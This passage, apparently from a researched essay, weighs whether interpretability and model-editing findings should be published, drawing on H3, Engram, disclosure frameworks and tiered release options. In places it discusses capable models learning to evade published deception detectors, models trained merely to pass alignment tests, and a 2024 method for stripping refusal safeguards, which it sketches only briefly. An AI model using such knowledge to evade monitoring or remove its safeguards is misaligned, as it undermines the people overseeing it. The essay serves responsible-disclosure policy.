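where Q, K and V are three vectors calculated from each token, and × multiplies them entry by entry. The shift step makes the previous token available. When the layer reads "2" in the example, the previous token is "a", so the inner product lets "2" into the memory. The memory keeps it for the rest of the text, and when "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases it. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the puzzles.

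The design also helped with real text. Here are the perplexities of six models with about 125 million weights each, where lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers, so the idea from interpretability was clearly useful. But it contributed less to the result that impressed people, a hybrid of H3 and attention that beat the transformer by 1.0 point. The older GSS design did almost as well once it had two attention layers, so H3 itself accounts for only 0.2 points of that lead.

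### Is H3 an exception?

People who favour publishing have often replied that such cases are very rare. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC, who are more cautious, largely agreed about the record up to 2023. They knew of two capabilities papers that the induction-heads work had motivated, but otherwise thought that interpreting particular networks had led to very few gains and that most progress had come from high-level ideas and trial and error. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions they collected, added that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse, though he named model editing as one of the exceptions.

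Hobbhahn and LawrenceC suspect that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to do much for anything, and that it will become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for alignment. Another contributor, Lucius, thinks proper alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2. He expects such knowledge to carry a high risk of large capability gains.

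By 2025 some interpretability researchers were presenting capability gains as an achievement. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against the charge that it never improves models. His examples include H3, a 2013 method that helped produce a record-setting image classifier, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved image transformers. He also counts the informal analysis behind better ways of representing word order, which helped make today's long prompts possible. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as interpretability, because the list of gains is long only under a broad definition like Potts's.

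Potts also says that interpretability hadn't come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became too sycophantic, for instance, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with further training and a new system prompt. Potts's claim is now somewhat out of date, because Anthropic has since used steering and other interpretability methods in safety tests of its models. Still, the view that interpretability has improved capabilities but not yet safety supports Soares's argument, especially coming from a defender of the field.

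The strongest counterexample to the "almost no effect" claim is *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026), which introduced Engram, a memory module from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Engram was based partly on an interpretability finding that a language model uses several early layers to work out what a multi-token name refers to. The researchers reasoned that a model could look up such names in a table and save those layers for harder work.

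Engram uses the last few tokens as an address in a very large table and retrieves a vector v. It then compares v's source entry with the model's current activations to calculate a gate between 0 and 1, and adds roughly gate × v to the running vector. If the entry doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and the lookup has little effect.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights this way and compared it with a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of weights and the same amount of computing. Engram raised the score on MMLU by 3.4 points. More surprisingly, it raised scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 5.0 points and on a programming test by 3.0 points. They used interpretability tools again to check why, and found that the early layers no longer had to reconstruct static knowledge, which left more layers for reasoning.

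The idea soon spread to larger models. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar memory. When the researchers set DeepSeek's tables to zero, its accuracy on questions about obscure people and works fell by 36.8 points, from about 52% to 16%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. This shows that the model depends on its tables. It doesn't show how much better the model is than one trained without tables, because that model would have stored its facts elsewhere. The evidence that the tables improve a model comes from the January comparison.

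Interpretability was one source of DeepSeek's idea to use tables of short word sequences, but language software used such tables long before transformers, and DeepSeek might have tried them anyway. Even so, the claim that interpretability has had almost no effect on capabilities was fair in 2023 but is hard to defend in late 2026.

Engram also fits a more hopeful possibility raised by Hobbhahn and LawrenceC, that understanding models better could lead to designs that are both stronger and easier to interpret. This may be better than getting the same strength from scale and trial and error. A fact stored at a known address in a table sounds easier to find than one spread over many MLPs. But Hobbhahn and LawrenceC expect developers to modify such designs by trial and error until they are hard to interpret again.

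### Does it matter who outnumbers whom?

The second premise is plausible, although nobody in this debate gives figures to support it. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC write that most people in machine learning either want to improve capabilities or have career reasons to do so. Mckernon and Shovelain suspect that commercially minded researchers vastly outnumber safety-minded ones.

Even if a paper helps capabilities researchers as well as safety researchers, secrecy may not be the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capabilities researchers have 100 useful ideas a year and safety researchers have 5. If a paper gives each group one more idea, capabilities work speeds up by 1% and safety work by 20%.

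Now suppose instead that every reader has the same small chance of finding a use for the paper, 1 in 500, and that it has 5,000 readers in capabilities and 250 in safety. On average it produces 10 extra capabilities ideas and half a safety idea. Both groups then speed up by 10%, because the larger group also had more ideas to begin with. (Laws and institutions don't speed up, so society still loses time to prepare.)

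The numbers of researchers alone therefore can't show that publication puts safety research further behind. For that to happen, a typical finding must also be easier to use for capabilities than for safety. Some critics of open publication believe it is, because they think making a model stronger is easier than aligning it. Some supporters of openness argue the opposite.

### Publishing can't be undone

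The premise that publishing is irreversible is the hardest of the three to dispute. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC point out that even if researchers could delete every copy of a paper, someone might remember the method and rebuild it. A researcher who waits can still publish later.

This is a good reason to pause before publishing something important, but a year's delay can also waste other safety researchers' time. They may rediscover the finding or build on a mistake it would have corrected.

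Experience with earlier papers doesn't help much in predicting the effects of publishing a new one, because a few findings have most of the impact. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC give the original transformer paper as an example of how much a single publication can matter. Someone who publishes five minor results without harm has learned little about what would happen with a major one.

Even if all three premises are true, they support holding back only some findings. In 2023 Soares guessed that the field wasn't close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth. He wanted researchers to prepare for private work before they needed it, ideally through a network of people at different organisations who share results and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it was much more important to stop publishing research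 aimed directly at capabilities. In light of Engram, his guess that such insights weren't close may have been a bit optimistic.

### The argument for openness

Safety researchers work in companies, universities and small non-profits, and some work alone. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC think alignment will probably require many of them to combine partial solutions. Combining them is much harder if findings circulate only among people who already know each other, and newcomers lose the most. Researchers who expect an audience also explain and check their work more carefully, and a publication record helps them get jobs and funding.

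Neel Nanda told Hobbhahn and LawrenceC that he wanted interpretability to become a large field with many academics, and he accepted that some of them would be excited about capabilities. He said he would still ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. But he thought that trying to trace every indirect effect was too hard and left people paralysed.

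Publishing also lets outsiders correct errors. Hase and colleagues could test whether causal tracing helps to choose which layer to edit because Meng and colleagues had published their method and anyone could download GPT-J. If ROME had stayed inside one laboratory, its developers might still be using tracing to choose layers. Members of a small trusted group can check each other's work, but they are likely to share the assumptions that most need checking.

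In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn (2022) argues that interpretability helps alignment more than capabilities. He draws on an example from biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous in order to develop a vaccine is a bad bet, because the virus is certain to exist and the vaccine may not work. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses is a better bet, because nobody has to create a new threat. He thinks interpretability is more like the second approach, because researchers can study existing models without making stronger ones.

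Hobbhahn's main reasons concern how directly people can use a finding to improve safety or capabilities. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, its developer can act immediately, for example by switching the model off. Someone who wants a stronger model still has to invent the improvement. Capabilities researchers can also make progress without understanding why a change works, by trying things and keeping whatever raises the score. Hobbhahn doubts that this will work for alignment, because a model that has only learned to look safe would pass a test of its behaviour, so someone has to check what it learned.

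These arguments work well for a tool that detects deception, but less well for a general theory of how transformers process text, which doesn't help anyone detect a problem and may immediately suggest a better design. Trial and error also gets more expensive as models grow, which gives companies a reason to look for insights instead. The argument that alignment needs interpretability supports doing the research, but doesn't by itself justify publishing it. Hobbhahn himself says that some forms of interpretability lack the advantage and that researchers can share risky results with a select group.

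A reader of his post raised a different problem, that a sufficiently capable model might learn from internet data how a published tool works and how to evade it. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC list this among their lesser concerns. They also worry that companies will train their models to pass published tests for deception. This is the same problem as training against a probe, except that publishing makes the probe available to everyone.

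### Attack, defence and software bugs

Hobbhahn's "defenders" are people working on alignment, and his "attackers" are mostly people improving capabilities. Whether publication helps people who want to do harm is a separate question, and Shevlane and Dafoe provide a framework for answering it.

To judge how much publishing helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They then ask whether attackers could use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others take a lot of money and expertise to apply. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

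Defenders also have to be able to use the knowledge, and they gain less from its publication if they would have found it themselves. For them to benefit, someone has to work on a solution, an effective one has to exist, and it has to reach everyone who needs protection, with drawbacks they will accept.

By these tests, it makes sense to publish a software flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does less to protect users.

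AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used ideas from the same field to argue for releasing everything immediately.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software vulnerabilities holds, because misuse of AI often exploits the way people live rather than a mistake in code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The deception relied on people recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. A closer parallel might be the method a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system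 in each building.

Detection is only a partial defense against misuse. The team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that the articles left after their detector filtered its output were harder to detect. An attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering. Catching faked voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls and would wrongly flag some real ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. They don't weigh this against the other benefits of open science, so they aren't recommending that researchers stop publishing.

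By this standard, model editing is probably worse than an ordinary software bug, because nobody can patch models that people have already downloaded. It is probably better than the telephone fraud, because defenders can often reverse an edit.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject two common excuses for publishing, that another group would soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This conflicts with judging each paper by its marginal risk. Suppose ten papers each cut the cost of an attack by 10%. Each one looks harmless, but together they lower the cost by about 65%, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one paper does, but it is a poor guide to a policy that covers all ten.

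### Judging each piece of work

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC take a middle position. They think researchers should decide case by case, based mainly on how much the work could advance alignment compared with capabilities. If work could greatly advance capabilities, they would first share it with a few trusted people. They would publish the rest widely.

As a rough guide, they consider foundational insights the riskiest because they can change how people design and train networks. Detection methods, such as probes, seem safer. A paper that adds evidence for an earlier finding, such as a description of one more circuit, carries very little risk. They also tell beginners not to worry about a first project, because it is very unlikely to do much harm.

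Mckernon and Shovelain also think it is safer to work out a model's values than its plans, because developers could use knowledge of how it plans to improve its planning. They worry more about tools that let an AI system interpret itself, since it might use them to improve itself. Their example in 2023 was GPT-4 writing explanations of neurons in GPT-2. Silico's AI agent, which plans and runs interpretability experiments, is much closer to the kind of tool that worries them.

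Judging case by case is hard to do in advance, as Hobbhahn and LawrenceC acknowledge. A researcher following their guide would probably have flagged the work on induction heads, which proposed a general explanation of how language models learn from a prompt. The finding behind Engram, that early layers identify what a name refers to, is a harder case. It sounds like a modest detail about existing models, and a careful researcher might well have put it in the low-risk group.

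The researchers consulted disagreed about how much the issue matters. One who signs as Richard would publish almost everything and thinks the issue is far down the list of things to worry about. Lucius wants confidentiality agreements in place before anyone has a dangerous result. Casper and Nanda would both make the decision earlier, when choosing projects, because they think a project whose results would be too dangerous to publish is usually a poor choice to begin with. This avoids the need for secrecy only when researchers can foresee what they will find.

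### Openness about what companies know

In 2023 the debate was mostly about what safety researchers should share publicly, but by 2026 some participants were asking what AI companies should share with safety researchers.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, discusses the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Everyone would be able to see almost anything that a researcher at an AI company can see, such as training code or the results of experiments, but model weights and customer data would stay protected. If one country disliked something the other was doing, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

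Cotra's main argument comes from METR's May 2026 report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and every question needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether a model reasons in internal representations instead of English, but not for a detailed description of how a company trains its models. This made it hard to discover problems nobody had thought of. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once a wider group could discuss it, they raised many new considerations.

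This supports the argument from outside review with direct experience, but it doesn't show that Soares was wrong. Under the proposed agreement, governments could forbid dangerous uses of what they saw. A researcher who publishes today has no such protection, and a rival company can use the finding however it likes. Cotra also admits that the proposal would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China. She expects a more limited arrangement built on outside auditors.

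In her later essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra makes a narrower demand, that companies make their evidence about risk public. After a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, people had begun to discuss how outsiders could verify companies' safety commitments. Cotra thinks this is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. She argues that nobody can develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays private and outsiders have to trust a company's judgment.

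Someone who agrees with Soares could accept most of this, because evidence that a model is dangerous often reveals little about how to build a better one. For example, Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested gave competitors very little they could use to train a stronger model. The hard cases are findings like those behind H3 and Engram, which explain how a model works and so suggest how to improve it.

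## Choosing what to release and to whom

A research group with a new way to edit facts in a model could publish the finding about where the model retrieves facts, the formula for the edit, the code, the test data, and any models the group has edited. An edited model is ready to use, but someone who has only the finding must still invent an editing method. The group can release each of these at a different time and to different people.

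The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and universities, has collected many options for releasing research. A group can publish only part of its code, such as the code that trains a model on one graphics card, which is much less open to misuse than code that spreads the training over hundreds. It can also announce a release date in advance, wait until another team is about to publish similar work, or release a weaker version first and watch what people do with it.

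### Forms of release and their costs

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Who can check the work | Who can build on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything, immediately | Anyone | Anyone |
| Delayed release | Everything, later | Anyone, after the delay | Anyone, after the delay |
| Release to vetted researchers | Code, data or weights, on request | The people the group approves | The same people, within agreed limits |
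| Controlled disclosure to reviewers | A public summary | A few reviewers, in confidence | Almost nobody |
| Internal use only | Nothing, or a product based on the work | Colleagues | Colleagues |

Full release lets other people check a finding, but they still have to do the checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers, including two on interpretability, and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Only one person scored the papers, and with such a tiny sample, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%.

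Delaying publication gives defenders time, but researchers can lose credit for a discovery. The Partnership on AI suggests that researchers publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text. Nobody can work out the paper from the hash, but once the paper appears, anyone can confirm that it matches. A delay can also backfire if a competitor launches a similar system in the meantime without any protections.

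Vetting is difficult because anyone can claim to be working on a defence, and turning people away leads to accusations of gatekeeping. For the riskiest models, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends restricting access, either by letting researchers with suitable credentials download the weights or by letting a wider group experiment in a sandbox without getting them. Downloads are better for research on editing, which usually requires changing weights or activations, but a single leak would amount to a full release. With a sandbox or another hosted service, the developer can monitor users and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits this approach, called "structured access", to Toby Shevlane. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an argument that outside evaluators miss more problems when their access is limited.

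### Guidance for authors and conferences

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should discuss with colleagues the possible consequences of their work and report these in their papers. They should also report how much computing they used, partly because this indicates what an attacker would need. Heads of research should review risks early, while a project can still change, and praise people who point out possible harms. Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

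The white paper asks authors to focus on the marginal capability their work adds, and to write more when the advance is larger. A paper on a fact editor slightly better than AlphaEdit could explain what the improvement makes easier and cite earlier work for the rest, which avoids pages of generic warnings. But a small improvement can also make a harmful use practical, and the white paper leaves such cases to the separate review.

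A more detailed proposal appeared in May 2026. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, address papers which argue that a highly capable model is safe enough, for instance to release. They want NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, to sort the evidence for each such claim into three tiers:

- **Public:** the authors release the test prompts, code and scoring rules, and the claim gets full weight. This is the default.
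- **Controlled:** if full release would create a material risk, reviewers examine the evidence in confidence and publish a statement on whether it is adequate. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** if even confidential review isn't feasible, the authors explain why. They can mention the result as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

For the most dangerous subjects, the controlled tier requires a panel of five to seven people. The proposal would start with at most five papers per conference.

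One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't show its evidence even in confidence, readers have learned something about the claim. They also accept that panels could leak material or become too close to the companies they review. Panel members would therefore have to be academics without company ties or staff of national AI safety institutes, and would have to step aside if they had worked with the authors in the past five years. These rules make sense, but they shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

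The proposal's link between secrecy and the strength of a claim would also be useful for editing methods, though it doesn't cover them as such. If a developer says that a dangerous capability can't be restored to its edited model but won't let outsiders try, readers should treat the claim as provisional. Casper and colleagues found that protections against restoring capabilities often fail much sooner when other teams test them.

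### Recognising a risk without reducing it

Authors can follow the advice to discuss misuse and still do little about it. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. In 31 of them, the researchers acknowledged that their work was dual use, meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. Only 7 of those 31 papers reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or explaining how to defend specifically against AI agents. Counting generic security advice raises the number to 16.

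Of the 54 papers, 49 described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated network. These precautions don't protect other people from later attacks that use the published agent. Nine papers reported getting around a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model.

Twenty-one teams released their code, and another six published the prompts used in their attacks. Four said they had withheld or restricted the code for security reasons. The other 23 didn't discuss availability, so readers can't tell whether they were being cautious or just hadn't released anything yet. The teams that released code or prompts were also more likely to acknowledge dual use (19 of 27, compared with 12 of the other 27).

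These papers come from a different area, so the percentages don't estimate what editing researchers do. An attacker can point a hacking agent at a victim, whereas someone with a fact editor still has to alter a model and persuade people to use it. The survey also covers only what papers report, so it would miss a private warning to a company. But the distinction between describing a risk and reducing it applies to editing too. For example, writing "this method could spread misinformation" in an ethics section doesn't help anyone find an edited model.

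Stricter rules may not change this. In 2026, six major security conferences reserved the right to reject papers that didn't meet their ethics requirements. Happe and Cito predict that authors will satisfy most of these rules by documenting possible harms. They want conferences to ask explicitly about release decisions and advice for defenders.

### What makers of editing tools released

Meng and colleagues published almost everything about ROME in 2022, including the code, interactive notebooks and the CounterFact test. In a short ethics section, they warn that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model, and they advise against treating language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings. That is sensible advice to users, but it doesn't help anyone detect or reverse an edit. The open release did help defenders about three years later. Because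 ROME was public, Youssef and colleagues could develop methods to detect and reverse edits, which they published in 2025.

The LACUNA release includes models, data and a list of the weights that hold the planted information. Other researchers couldn't easily reconstruct this list, since a classifier that Boglioni and colleagues trained to spot these weights did barely better than guessing. Their paper has no ethics statement, but using invented people removed the most obvious risk. Someone could still try their technique for recovering deleted data on a model that had memorised real people's details. The technique is simple enough that publishing it probably adds little risk, though a sentence explaining this would have been useful.

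Goodfire treats its product and its research findings differently. It sells its tool, Silico. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, offers access on request to companies that are training or fine-tuning models, and doesn't discuss misuse. In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire discusses risks, mainly whether training would ruin the detectors and whether interpretability could speed up the creation of superintelligence. It also expects to release substantial amounts of its interpretability research.

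Goodfire took more specific precautions with an earlier tool, Ember. The company says it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before release, and filtered what users sent and received. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Giving different audiences different levels of access like this works best when the company runs the model. If a customer holds the weights, as many companies training their own models do, hiding a feature in the tool doesn't stop the customer from finding the same direction another way. Requiring customers to request access also doesn't show that Goodfire screens them for misuse, since companies often sell expensive software this way.

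### Questions to ask before a release

The guidance and the evidence on misuse suggest five questions:

1. **Who gains?** Consider who could use the work but couldn't have produced it, and whether they are mostly attackers, defenders or people building stronger models.
2. **What is already available?** Compare the work with the best public alternative, including plain fine-tuning. If many groups are making similar small advances, consider their combined effect too.
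3. **Can anyone patch the affected models?** This is usually possible for a hosted model, but not for copies that people have already downloaded.
4. **Which detail carries the risk?** It may be the central idea, but it may also be a dataset, a setting or a program that makes the method easy to run.
5. **Would a defence be ready first?** If so, the group should identify who will build it, how long they need and how it will reach the people at risk.

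The fifth question is often hard to answer because, as the Partnership on AI points out, there may be nobody obvious to warn. With model editing, researchers can contact the model's developer, sites that host copies and groups working to detect edits, but none of them can reach every user.

The Partnership on AI also suggests that a group imagine regretting its decision a year from now, first if it published and then if it did not. This is useful because the five questions are mostly about harm, and a group that thinks only about harm will tend to withhold too much.

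### Four cases

The verdicts below come from applying these questions to four kinds of work. They aren't settled norms, and someone who weighs the risks differently could reasonably disagree.

A tool for dissecting units, like the one behind GANPaint, helps researchers understand image generators and lets users edit one picture at a time. Similar tools have been public since 2018, and ordinary photo editors are already more useful for faking pictures. There is no safeguard to patch and no detail worth hiding, so the group that built it should release everything, including the code and the demo. If the group has also trained a new generator that produces convincing pictures of real people, it should decide separately whether to release that model, because the risk comes from the generator and not from the dissection tool.

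It is harder to decide whether to release a new fact editor. Developers and attackers could both use it, but both already have ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and fine-tuning. If it is only slightly more accurate than these, withholding it would achieve little. The main worry is that existing detectors may not recognise its edits, since Mao and colleagues found that detectors do badly on editing methods they weren't trained on. So the group should make several hundred known edits and give the altered models to people who work on detection and reversal, then publish the method and code on a date announced in advance, perhaps two or three months later. It should clearly label any edited models it releases. If the edits are unusually hard to detect, there is a case for holding back the code for longer. Someone who asks what the whole field should do, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, might be stricter.

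The third case is a method like SGTM, which confines hazardous knowledge to chosen weights so that a developer can delete them. It mostly benefits developers who train models from scratch. An attacker gains little, because anyone who can train a model on hazardous text could do so without confining the knowledge. The risky pieces are the labelled hazardous text, the full model and any removable module that holds the knowledge. The group should therefore publish the method, the code and tests on a harmless stand-in, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology articles from Wikipedia. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining real personal data in a similar way, and the people they invented would be a suitable stand-in.

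The group should keep the hazardous pieces internal, or share them under supervision with a few vetted testers. To support a claim that the deletion worked on the real hazard, it could use controlled disclosure to let reviewers compare the full and restricted models. It can also release the restricted model's weights if attempts to restore the deleted knowledge have had little enough success. Releasing the weights is a separate decision from publishing the method, and a mistake would be much harder to correct.

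The last case is a finding that exposes how a safeguard works, such as the mechanism behind a model's refusals. Developers and people who rely on the safeguard need to know about the weakness, but attackers can often use the finding almost immediately, as they did with the 2024 finding about refusals.

For a new finding of this kind, the group should privately give developers the full details and a deadline. Meanwhile, it can warn the public that the safeguard is unreliable without explaining how to get around it. Companies that host their own models can use the time to add other protections. The delay won't fix open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it may allow developers to protect the next release. After the deadline, the group should publish enough for others to check the finding, but it doesn't have to publish a program that strips safeguards from popular models,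 or the stripped models themselves.

This plan fails if the warning gives away the method. The 2024 method needs little more than the difference between two averages, so a skilled reader might reconstruct it from a one-sentence description. The group should ask someone outside the project to try reconstructing the method from a draft of the warning. If they succeed within a day or two, the group should leave out the mechanism or delay the warning until developers have had time to respond. If the method is already public, as the 2024 one is, withholding another description mainly makes it harder for defenders to study.
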